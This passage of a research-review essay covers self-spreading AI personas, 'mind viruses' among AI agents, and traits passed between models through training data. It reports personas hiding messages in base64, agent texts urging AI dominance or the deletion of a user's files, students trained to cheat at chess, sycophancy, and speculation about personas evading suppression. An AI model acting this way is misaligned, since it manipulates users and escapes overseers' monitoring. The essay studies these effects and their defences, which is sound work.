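Some of the personas' behaviour looks purposeful. Users with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes, and the persona often steered the project. In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, an encoding people can't read at a glance. Lopez decoded the messages, which contained rules against violence and, according to CivAI, a posting schedule for spreading what she took to be seeds. But a model playing an awakened AI would probably talk about survival and secret plans whether or not anything in it pursued those goals. Lopez thinks it most likely that the personas fell by chance into a pattern that perpetuates itself, and that most are not malicious.

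Another possibility is that users spread the texts to help what they believe is a mind in distress. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* compared the essay to an account of Christianity that describes it as a text that infects people and never mentions what Christians believe. Lopez replied that a relationship can be parasitic despite good intentions, since an ant infected by the fungus *Cordyceps* might feel happy too. The two positions are compatible, because the commenter was explaining why people share the texts and Lopez was describing how sharing them affects those people. The commenter also argued that predicting which personas will spread requires knowing what moves people to share them.

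Models may also produce similar personas independently, much as storytellers rebuild the same tale through cultural attraction. Most cases seem to have begun without a seed, according to CivAI. Some users were upset to find strangers posting what they had taken for their own discoveries, which suggests that the themes arose many times. Stronger evidence comes from Lopez, who induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, according to TechRepublic. This small Google model's training data ended in August 2024, so the model can't have learned the behaviour from the posts of 2025, though it may have learned it from older writing about conscious machines.

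If so, a seed may work like a prion, an analogy that another commenter on Lopez's essay suggested. Prions are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold on contact. They pass on very little information, because the other proteins could already take that shape.

The timing also fits this explanation. Cases surged after a model update and declined when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Food poisoning from a single restaurant follows the same course, although the customers don't infect each other. The timing doesn't rule out contagion, since GPT-4o may have been the model in which shared prompts worked best.

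### Following one seed

Suppose a user writes several versions of a seed, tests them, and posts one on Reddit. Other people copy the wording, while the model's weights stay the same. A reader may edit the seed or ask the resulting persona to write a new one. Readers also choose which seeds to try and repost, and moderators delete some.

If 1,000 people read the post, 5% try the seed, it works for half of those, and one in ten of the successful users posts their own version, the seed leads to 2.5 new posts. With only 100 readers per post, it leads to 0.25 and soon stops spreading. The success rate of one half comes from Lopez, and the other numbers are invented. Small audiences may have been typical. Many of the accounts drew little or no engagement, according to *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post that retells The Verge's reporting.

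A seed can spread without passing on any trait of the persona that wrote it. Traits are inherited only if differences between seeds produce matching differences between the resulting personas. A researcher could test this by giving one model a seed from a flattering persona, a seed from a blunt one, and a plain request for a mystical character, many times each. Flattery would be heritable if the flattering persona's seed produced personas that flattered more than those from the other two prompts, and if the seeds those personas wrote did so as well. If all three prompts produced much the same character, the seeds would only be triggering it, not passing on traits. Spores should pass on more, because they describe a particular persona in detail.

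### Rebuilding GPT-4o

Shortly before GPT-4o's retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that people were setting up their own versions of the model. They used the API, the interface through which programmers call a model, and trained the replacement with the original GPT-4o.

Users who reach GPT-4o through the API get the same weights, but only while OpenAI keeps the service running. Training another model on GPT-4o's answers, a form of distillation, can preserve some of its manner after the original is no longer available. The copy is less exact because the new model has different weights and learns that manner only from the answers it is trained on.

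These users were deliberately trying to copy GPT-4o's warmth. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but that only GPT-4o "made me feel it". A copy that reproduced this warmth might well reproduce the sycophancy too, though a user who disliked flattery could leave flattering answers out of the training data. Quiroz-Gutierrez doesn't report how many people tried to make copies or how well the copies worked.

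### Ideas that spread between AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor. Agents can send text to each other without a person copying it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas could spread this way. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads an agent adopting it to pass it on to others. To obtain such ideas, they had a language model write and revise texts over several generations and kept the ones that spread best.

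In the first set of experiments, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One started with an idea and could only send messages. Another agent counted as infected only if, at the end, its own notes clearly advocated the idea. Concern for whales or for the welfare of AI systems spread widely. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on GPT-5.4 or either of two Claude models. If the first agent could reach the team only through one intermediary, the ideas seldom spread beyond that intermediary.

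In the second set, agents met in pairs. After each meeting, Papadopoulos and colleagues erased the conversation, so an idea could survive only in an agent's files. Some texts promoted an ideology, and others asked for a particular action, from writing an advertisement to deleting a user's files. The table shows what happened when agents infected with the second type of text met a new agent.

| Where the infected agent kept the text | Share of infected agents | New agent infected | Carrier failed to pass it on | New agent did not adopt it |
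|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its standing instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

On average, weighted by these shares, a carrier infected about half of the agents it met. The number of infected agents would therefore grow if each carrier met more than two uninfected agents, which is equivalent to R0 > 1 for a pathogen.

The rate depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the text in its standing instructions, the model deleted it and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, so greater capability did not guarantee resistance. Agents with a task of their own spread the texts less, mostly because they focused on the task and neglected to pass the texts on.

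The most effective control was a short warning about self-spreading ideas. It stopped the action texts completely, and agents that received it often persuaded the carrier to delete its copy. The researchers then tried to evolve texts that could overcome the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of the more than 150 they tested spread beyond the first recipient. The warning acts like a vaccine that blocks infection and transmission, so it should not favour more harmful strains the way a vaccine that only keeps hosts alive can.

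### How the ideas changed as they spread

Some ideological texts kept spreading after they had lost their ideology. For example, a text promoting American dominance turned into a message about the stability of the computer system the agents ran on. Each agent retold the message in its own words, and the retellings drifted towards what agents found easier to accept. In the Price equation, this change belongs to the copying term.

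Papadopoulos and colleagues found that some texts avoided this drift by including an instruction for each recipient to copy them exactly. Selection for texts that kept their content after two meetings therefore favoured more accurate inheritance, which any further selection depends on.

Copying was accurate but occasionally introduced changes. The researchers followed four action texts through 20 successive meetings and then tested the surviving variants on new agents. For two of the four texts, some variants spread better than the original. These two texts showed variation, inheritance and differences in success, so they meet all of Lewontin's conditions. However, the setting was artificial because the researchers had wiped every file except the standing instructions, so the text could survive only there.

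### Resonance, persistence and convergence

Many of the texts described agents as resonating with each other, carrying a memory that must persist, or moving towards a great convergence. Spiral personas write in a similar way. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared successful texts with newly written, unselected ones to find out whether selection had favoured these themes.

| Theme | New texts, original instructions | New texts, reworded instructions | Successful texts |
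|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| Consciousness or persistence | 96% | 53% | 99% |
| Convergence | 50% | 45% | 14% |

Resonance and convergence were rarer among the successful texts, which suggests that they did not help a text spread. Persistence was already so common that it had little room to increase. The original instructions partly prompted this theme by mentioning that agents lose their memory of each conversation. The themes therefore came mostly from the language model that wrote the texts. Other models also used them when asked to write self-spreading ideas, except Llama 3.3, which rarely did.

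The themes may still have helped a little. Texts promoting harmful ideologies generally spread less well after the researchers removed the themes, although rewriting the texts in other ways also weakened them. Removing the themes made no consistent difference to texts that asked for an action. When the researchers strengthened the themes directly in two models' internal activity, the models became more likely to message another agent. However, the themed texts used to locate that activity may also have urged agents more strongly to spread the idea, which could explain the result.

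This makes spiral personas harder to trace. If most models use the same imagery when they write about persisting and spreading, two personas that share it may not have come from the same earlier persona.

### Agents on a real network

Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for mind viruses on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with tens of thousands of members at its peak. They began with 1.4 million posts made up to 18 March 2026 and removed a spam campaign that accounted for half of them. In the rest, they found about 2,000 posts by about 400 authors that tried to start something like a mind virus.

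None of these attempts clearly spread from agent to agent. In the most prominent one, seven accounts posting at regular intervals produced most of the messages. A few other agents followed the text's instruction to repost it, but there is no sign that anyone copied it from them, and the activity died out when the seven accounts stopped. A joke religion with a crustacean theme did slightly better, and continued to attract posts for a while after its main promoter slowed down. But it had also become popular with people, who may have told their agents to join in.

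A simulated version of the network gave similar results. Agents distrusted what they read in posts, and those that adopted an idea mixed it with other topics when they posted about it. No text infected a second agent in this way. The researchers had some success only when a program installed the text directly in an agent's files, so its spread didn't depend on an agent copying the instructions correctly.

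### Whether flattery helped anything spread

Spiral personas flattered their users, giving them titles such as "Flamebearer" and a part in a new era. Lopez believes that this inflated self-importance, as well as altruism, led users to act on the personas' behalf. A commenter who had known people with schizophrenia thought it more likely that the personas had reinforced a sense of importance that users already had. In either case, flattery could have kept people talking. Lopez did not compare whether more flattering personas led to more seeds, spores or new users, which would be needed to show that flattery also helped the personas spread.

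A persona's claim to be conscious may matter more than its praise, since the claim gives people a reason to act. Many spiral personas describe an "ache" at losing their memory when a chat ends. A user who believes this can help by saving a spore or campaigning for the model, while a user who just enjoys the praise can keep enjoying it in private.

Sycophancy could also help start a persona without being passed on with it. A sycophantic model is more likely to agree that it is awake when a user raises the idea, so an update that made GPT-4o more agreeable could have produced many spiral personas at once. The seeds that users then posted might produce the same mystical character in a less sycophantic model, which would contradict its users more often.

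The experiments with agents did not measure flattery. Some of the texts gave the recipient an important role, such as guardian of a memory that would otherwise be lost, and this may have worked partly as flattery. But the texts relied more on the wish to persist, claims of duty and making the requested action seem useful. Papadopoulos and colleagues could test flattery as they tested the recurring themes, by removing the praise from successful texts and measuring how well the texts spread without it.

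## How model outputs carry traits into later models

A seed or a spore copies a persona without changing the model that produces it. Selection can build up a trait over generations of models only if each new model inherits some of what people favoured in the last. Suppose users' reactions add 10 percentage points of flattery to every new model. If each model also keeps half of its predecessor's accumulated rise, the total rise levels off at 20 points, compared with 50 points if each model keeps 80%.

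A new model can learn from an older one by pre-training on text about it, imitating its responses, or training on its judgments.

### Text about a persona

The best-known case of inheritance through pre-training is Sydney, the persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Microsoft changed the chatbot within weeks so that users could no longer reach Sydney, but by then transcripts and news stories had spread across the web. To document what newer models had picked up, Milička and Bednářová asked 12 models from five companies to write children's fables (*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, 2026). Each fable featured two animals and contained a hidden metaphor for a topic, such as how humans and AI live together. The models wrote with no standing instructions, with the original Bing instructions, or with the single line "You are Sydney". With six topics and 21 pairs of animals,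 testing every combination took 4,536 requests.

The single line doesn't describe Sydney's character, so anything distinctive about Sydney in the resulting fables must come from training. The original Sydney often repeated nearly identical phrases, probably because of a technical fault in how Bing generated text. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which a different company released more than two years later, did the same when told it was Sydney. An animal in one of its fables says, "I'm overwhelmed. I'm scattered. I'm insecure." A quirk of one company's software seems to have become part of a character that other companies' models can play.

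Milička and Bednářová offer this as an example and did not count how often it happened. They also did not test whether a prompt with an arbitrary name, such as "You are Margaret", would produce the same style. Even if the style comes from Sydney, the models may have learned it from people's imitations rather than from Sydney's own words.

The corpus is therefore evidence that a persona can persist in later models, but it can't show that selection made Sydney more common. The researchers asked for Sydney in two-thirds of their requests and did not measure how often it appears unprompted. People wrote so much about Sydney because it alarmed them. A chatbot that quietly flatters its users gives them less to write about, so notorious personas may be more likely than flattering ones to reach later models this way. The manifestos that spiral personas wrote could enter training data in the same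 way.

### Responses that older models wrote

Sycophancy is already common in small open models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and other models wrote many of the examples used in that training. Companies rarely publish which traits such examples pass on, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd verbal habit through several releases.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to be higher for responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions as in responses with them.

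OpenAI retired the Nerdy persona in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never offered it, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and its SFT data contained many goblin mentions. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes the habit more common, some of the resulting responses become SFT examples, and the model trained on them shows the habit more readily. It is unclear how much of the increase came from this loop, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the faulty reward. Flattery is harder to search for than this habit because it has no keyword like "goblin".

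Sycophancy can pass to a later model through data that contains almost no examples of it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined the preference data for OLMo 3. In nearly half of the pairs, a large model had written the preferred response and a much smaller model had written the rejected one, so that OLMo 3 would learn from the difference in quality. The large model also gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller one when a user objected.

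| Training of OLMo 3 | Correct answers given up after an objection |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 12% |
| SFT, then all the preference data | 32% |
| SFT, then only the pairs from the two models | 35% |
| The same pairs with preferred and rejected swapped | 0.6% |

Training on such pairs makes a model write more like one teacher and less like the other, including in ways the developer never considered. A preference for agreement in the data cannot explain the result, because when only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred response just 10.6% of the time. Sycophancy seems to have come along with ability, since larger and more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

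The size of the effect depends on the test and the training data. Yang and colleagues found that the same stage of OLMo 3's training raised sycophancy by only about 3 points on maths and medical questions. Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic during its original preference training, which used GPT-4o's ratings of responses from many models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the same large and small models, its sycophancy more than doubled.

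### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that distillation can pass on a trait through data with no apparent connection to it. They called this subliminal learning. In the main experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

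*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) repeated this with teachers set up to love or hate something. Students of owl-loving teachers named the owl in 9% of answers, and students of crimson-loving teachers named crimson in 65%. With teachers that hated owls or crimson, the figures were 0% and 3%, so the teachers' numbers had carried their attitude as well as the topic.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. In learning to imitate those numbers, the student acquires a similar shift, which makes it favor owls too. A different model represents owls differently, so training it on the same numbers should transfer much less of the preference.

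Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They trained many small students on numbers generated by teachers that preferred a certain animal, and counted the students that favoured it more than any student of a neutral teacher did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in points |
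|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, pre-training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can pass between models that don't share a starting model, but the transfer is much weaker. Successive versions of a chatbot often start from the same pre-trained model, so a company could withdraw a flattering version and still pass on some of its manner by leaving its responses, even those about unrelated subjects, in the next version's training data.

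How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. LoRA saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In one experiment, a preference for wolves rose from 9% to 50% with a medium-sized set of added weights but only to about 10% with the largest set. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened if the student's standing instructions changed after training. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't essential.

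Students can also pick up more consequential traits from a teacher model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to tamper with the game when playing chess, then trained students on number sequences it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The paper cites other work in which students picked up sycophancy subliminally. Students may not inherit the exact trait, however. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student often becomes more likely to show the teacher's trait or a related one.

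### Models that judge their own work

Developers increasingly use models to judge which responses are better. If judges favour their own responses, their style could spread through the training data of other models. Researchers have studied this bias since 2023, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that simple comparisons can make a judge look biased when it prefers its own answer because that answer is better.

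*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares judges' rankings of medical answers with outside models' rankings of the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside models did, even though the answers were unlabeled. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, whereas deliberate self-promotion would presumably have increased it. The judges seem to favor a style that they also write in.

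Much of that taste may be common to all models. Laurito and colleagues had five older models choose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same item. For products, the models chose GPT-4's description 77–95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to see whether each model had an extra preference for its own writing. The estimate was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so there may have been none. Such judges would make text in the general style of language models more common without favouring any one model's descendants.

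Models also favour their own names. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to match each word with one of two chatbots. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o's answers favoured GPT over Gemini for 98% of words. Through the API, where the model was not told what it was, the figure was 53%. It rose to 94% when the researchers told the model it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when they told it it was Gemini. The bias follows the name in the instructions, so GPT-4o run under a rival's name would favour the rival.

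Parikh's *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) is the largest test for brands, covering 102 models. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But models did not favour their makers' other products. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did. If models generally promoted their makers, they should have favoured these products too. The preference for Claude may simply come from training a model to know its own name.

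None of these results shows that a model aims to spread. It would be evidence of such an aim if a judge favoured itself more when it was told that its verdict would decide which model a company released. But a bias can help a trait spread without any aim. Parikh found that preference training moved Tülu 3's recommendations 8 points towards the brands favoured by GPT-4o, which had judged its training data, even though that data contained almost no brand comparisons. Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that judged the data, and did not test whether a judge can pass on a preference for its own maker's assistant.

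### Amplification without users

Repeated training on model outputs can change how common a trait is even if nobody prefers it. If each model perfectly imitated a random sample of its predecessor's responses, a trait would on average stay as common as before, but chance could eliminate rare traits. For example, a trait that appears in one of every thousand responses has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, which would leave the next model no examples to learn it from.

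Common traits can grow as well, because developers often generate text with a setting that makes a model's likelier responses even more likely. Suppose 60% of a model's responses are flattering, which is odds of 3 to 2, and the setting squares those odds. The share of flattering responses in the training data is then 69%. If each new model imitates its data exactly and the developer repeats the process, the share reaches 84% in the second round and 96% in the third. Had flattery started at 40%, it would have fallen to 4% by the third round, because the process amplifies whatever the first model did most of the time.

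Models used as judges may also pass on traits. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a judge's preference for an animal could pass to a student model through the judge's choices between responses, and that in some cases the effect grew in a second round of training. There is little evidence about longer sequences of training rounds. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats whether traits persist over repeated distillation as an open question.

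### Filtering the training data

Developers can try to remove examples that would pass on an unwanted trait. Deleting only those that visibly show it may not be enough, because *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that hidden transfer can survive a faithful paraphrase. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method that uses the model's internal activity instead. A persona vector is the average difference in that activity between responses with and without a trait, like the direction Yang and colleagues used to study sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that these vectors change most early in pre-training, so a developer can extract them before post-training begins.

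To score a training example, the developer compares the model's activity on the example's response with its activity on the response the model would have given. The further the difference points along the vector, the more the example should push the model towards the trait. The researchers tried this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large set of real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the examples with the highest sycophancy scores became more sycophantic than models trained on random examples, and those trained on the lowest-scoring examples typically became less so. The pattern held after another language model had removed the openly sycophantic examples. Some requests for romantic roleplay scored high, although they had not looked like a problem.

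The method is fairly fast. In *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), it took 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for influence functions, a standard way to estimate each example's effect on a model. At 142 seconds per thousand, a million examples would take about 39 hours. A simpler version that skips the model's own response took 57 seconds per thousand. In many of the paper's tests, the faster methods filtered out harmful examples about as well as influence functions did.

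Developers can also correct the model itself. Pushing its activity away from the sycophancy vector after training reduces the trait but makes the model less capable. Anthropic found that pushing towards the vector during training worked better, because the weights then don't have to change as much to fit the sycophantic examples. The model's score on a standard test fell little or not at all.

A persona vector detects only a trait chosen in advance. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) stresses this limitation after screening data for eight traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) offers a way around it by searching for a written instruction that would make a model produce the data. Given number sequences from teacher models with a preference for a particular animal, the method found an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

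Filtering also works poorly when a trait is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Blank, Ying and colleagues used a related method to remove up to 60,000 of OLMo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs, and sycophancy did not fall. They estimate that a developer could discard more than 70% of the pairs without reducing sycophancy. They recommend controlling the source instead by taking the preferred and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic. A developer would then need to test only a handful of models rather than every response those models wrote.

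## Where the comparison with virulence holds and fails

Lopez called spiral personas parasitic mainly to describe what she had seen. Raymond Douglas, who researches agency and optimisation, took the word more literally in the February 2026 essay *Persona Parasitology*. Douglas reasoned that if these personas are parasites, biologists' theories about when parasites become more or less harmful should predict how the personas will change, and people can check those predictions later.

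### The pattern and its symptom

Douglas considers the persona that talks to the user a symptom of the parasite, which is the pattern of information behind the persona. The pattern can be stored in a prompt, a model or someone's memory and, like a virus, can't act on its own. Its hosts are people and models. In Hull's terms, the pattern is the replicator and the persona is the interactor.

A persona's good intentions don't make the pattern harmless. A persona might sincerely fear deletion and want only company. If its distress moves users to post its words on forums, the pattern spreads, even if those users lose sleep or friends. Douglas adds that a pattern might even gain an advantage by producing personas that appear to suffer, or that really do.

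How much harm a pattern can do and still spread should depend on its route. The table sets out the routes in the essay.

| Route | Biological counterpart | What the pattern needs from the user | Harm it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | Close contact between hosts | Continued use for weeks or months | Low |
| Public posts of seeds and manifestos | Carriage by an insect or other go-between | Enough health to keep posting for a while | Higher |
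| Text that later models train on | Survival in soil or water | A single upload | Highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Direct spread among other hosts | Nothing | No limit from harm to people |

Douglas expects patterns to specialise, since few would do well on every route. The public route is the hardest to judge, because a visibly unwell person makes a poor advocate but a breakdown can also attract attention.

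In biology, close contact helps a parasite reach new hosts, but a persona that one user keeps for years and tells nobody about leaves no copies unless the user moves it to another model or a company trains on the conversations. A user who carries a persona from model to model resembles a parent who passes a parasite to its offspring, and in experiments that kind of transmission favoured milder parasites. However, a user can stay loyal to a persona without doing well, and Douglas worries about personas that win as much devotion as possible while leaving the user just able to function.

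The argument that public routes favour harm is weaker. When biologists compared parasites that survive outside their hosts, they found no consistent link between survival and virulence. Even where harm doesn't reduce spread, selection favours it only if it produces more copies. If a manifesto spreads equally well whether or not its author is in crisis, selection won't make crises more common. Douglas similarly concedes that it is unclear whether patterns spread through messages between AI systems would become harmful, even though nothing would select against harm to people.

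### The virulence formula applied to personas

The basic model of virulence shows what these arguments depend on. Nobody has measured the model's quantities for any persona, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

Suppose each user of a persona introduces it to b new people a month. The relationship ends for ordinary reasons, such as boredom or the replacement of the model, at a rate d. It also ends because of harm at a rate sa, where a is the level of harm and s is how strongly harm drives users away. Each user then brings in, on average,

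R0 = b(a)/(d + sa)

new users. If b rises with harm and levels off, as in the earlier example, the level of harm that spreads best is the square root of kd/s. Setting s to 1 gives the original model. The table keeps k at 0.4 and B at 1.5.

| Situation | d | s | Harm that spreads best | R0 at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm ends the relationship | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.67 |
| Harm drives users away a quarter as strongly | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 3.75 |
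| Harm never ends the relationship | 0.1 | 0 | No optimum | Rises towards 15 |
| Relationships end sooner for other reasons | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Selection favors an intermediate level of harm only if harm ends the spread sooner. If it doesn't, R0 keeps rising with harm, from 5 at a level of 0.2 to 10 at 0.8. This could be the case for a manifesto that keeps circulating whatever happens to its author.

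The last row shows what could happen if companies replaced their models much faster. A persona would lose little by driving away users it was about to lose anyway, so the best level of harm rises from 0.2 to 0.6. But even at that level, each user brings in only 0.6 others, so the persona dies out. At 0.2, each user would bring in only 0.45 others, and the persona would disappear sooner. Faster replacement would therefore favour more harmful personas but eliminate the milder ones and the harmful ones alike, unless they also reached more people. Users can weaken this effect by moving a persona to the new model.

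The formula also shows what happens when a company removes personas in response to complaints. Suppose harm ends a persona's spread only through complaints, and users complain only about harm they notice. Then s is the share of the harm that users notice. A persona with a harm level of 0.2, all of which users notice, has an R0 of 1.67. A persona that does twice as much harm, but whose users notice only a quarter of it, has an R0 of 3.75. Removing personas in response to complaints would favour the second persona because it attracts half as many complaints.

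With flattery, gushing praise disappears first and quiet agreement survives, as happened in OpenAI's rollback. A company can avoid this by testing for sycophancy directly, because a good test also catches flattery that users don't notice.

### Four predictions and the evidence so far

The essay makes four predictions, and only the first has explicit failure conditions. Douglas expected spiral personas to split into distinct strains within about a year. The strains might differ in how long they maintained relationships and in whether they suited Reddit or Discord. If the personas still had the same behaviour, imagery and audience in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. If individual personas often used several routes, the parasite comparison would be less useful.

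The available descriptions from August and September 2026 count against the prediction on both points. Brinsa describes one set of mystical themes, which users spread through posts, newsletters, websites, books and custom chatbots. Some of these users seemed to be writing for future training data. *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports the same belief on Reddit, Discord, LinkedIn, Substack and X.

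This evidence is weak, though. Both accounts rely on Lopez's work, and Loupia's case count is for 2025. People who look for spirals will find personas that talk about spirals and miss any strain that has dropped the imagery. No one seems to have published a comparison of how much harm personas do on different routes, which the theory most needs. Douglas allowed that strains might take longer to separate if the phenomenon stayed small, but added that parasitology would then be of little use for predicting it.

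The second prediction is that personas will converge on features that help them spread, such as a wish to persist, advocacy for AI rights and close partnerships with users, while decorative features such as spirals and alchemical symbols should come and go. So far the spirals have lasted. But such imagery wasn't essential in the experiments on AI agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved new texts after telling the language model that wrote them to avoid the recurring themes, and some still spread well.

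It is hard to say what would refute this prediction. Douglas suggests that spirals may turn out to be functional because they are associated with recursion and growth. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* argues that stable symbols help an idea spread where recognition attracts people, but hurt it where recognition gets it blocked. On that view, spiral believers who run their own models should settle on fixed symbols, as religions do, while personas on company platforms should keep changing. This prediction is more specific than the original, but nobody has tested it.

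Douglas's third prediction was that if companies suppressed these personas, subtler ones would appear within months, using new imagery or unmonitored channels. Douglas saw an early version in the base64 messages that Lopez decoded, and wanted to know whether later evasion would look like the product of careful reasoning or of selection. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, and its newer models push back more against delusional ideas. Since then, people have recorded a decline in these personas but no new disguises. In the comments on the essay, a moderator of the Reddit forum r/ControlProblem estimated that such submissions had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number. The moderator was giving an impression rather than a count, and would also miss a well-disguised persona.

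Fourth, Douglas expected more very mild personas and a continuing supply of very harmful ones, with fewer in between, but was particularly unsure of this. There is no evidence either way, because nobody has measured harm across a representative sample of personas. News reports are no substitute, since they over-represent dramatic cases, and people whose relationships with personas are uneventful have little to report.

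The decline also has a simpler explanation than a parasitological one. One commenter argues that new cases largely stopped when GPT-4o disappeared, so the behaviour must have been a set of habits trained into that model. A model rewarded for upvotes could easily learn to produce mystical text when a conversation drifts that way and, with more difficulty, to steer susceptible users in that direction. The commenter doubts that GPT-4o could have learned to change people's personalities over months, and regards the spores and secret messages as superficial. Another commenter, who had tracked the original cases, reported that about half were still active in December 2025. Paying customers could still use GPT-4o then, so the count doesn't show whether the personas could persist without it.

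### Whether personas meet the theory's requirements

The theory of virulence requires measurable transmission, heritable traits, a link between harm and spread, and enough generations for selection to work.

Transmission is easiest to measure among AI agents. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each assistant infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others. The comparable number among people is unknown. Lopez's later estimate of 10,000 cases is compatible with an R0 of zero, since the persona might have appeared without a seed in every case. To calculate R0, a researcher would have to find out how many users had first tried someone else's text.

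Inheritance is reliable when people or agents copy a file. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), which cites work by Li, reports that agents on Moltbook mostly follow their personality files and respond little to social feedback. A trait in the file should therefore pass to any agent that receives the file, but agents should pick up little from talking to each other. Models can also inherit a character through training, as Milička and Bednářová found with Sydney. But nobody has tested whether a flattering persona's seed produces more flattering personas than a blunt persona's seed does.

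The trade-off between harm and spread requires that harmful flattery attract users and that the harm eventually drive them away. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that the first can happen, but the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues gave little sign of the second. If users become dependent on a persona, the harm may even lengthen the relationship, which would make s negative, and the formula would then set no limit on harm.

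Among AI agents, the link between harm and transmission may be reversed. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones because many models refused them. If transmission falls as harm rises, selection favours the mildest version of an idea, even when harm never shortens the time it spreads. This protection depends on the agents recognising the harm, so a text that disguises it could still spread well.

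The number of generations differs greatly between the loops. Suppose 1% of copies have a trait, and those copies leave 1.5 times as many descendants as the others. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by half each generation, and carriers become the majority after 12 generations. If users rewrite and repost a seed every two weeks, that takes less than six months. If each generation is a new model released every three months, it takes three years, during which the company will probably change its training methods several times. Spiral personas may have had enough time for selection to act, but only if their seeds kept reaching new users.

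### Objections to treating personas as parasites

Mutations are blind, but a model can work out what would persuade a reader and write it. One commenter thought this undermined many of the predictions, since an AI could improve its message without waiting for selection. Douglas had listed the same difficulty. A reply compared the process to human culture, in which people developed elaborate ways of preparing food without knowing why they worked, because trial and error across a society explored more than any individual could by reasoning. Selection among personas could similarly find things that no model would think of.

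*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes processes that this objection treats as one. Darwinian evolution, as the paper uses the term, selects among existing versions of a model or agent, while Lamarckian evolution passes on improvements that a version has learned. Agents can also direct the search by deciding how much effort to spend on it. In the paper's model, learning closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to the best possible performance in each generation. If that fraction were 30%, only 17% of the gap would remain after five generations, even if no version had left more copies than another. Such learning is a form of guided variation, so a steady improvement in a persona's ability to spread would not by itself show that selection had occurred.

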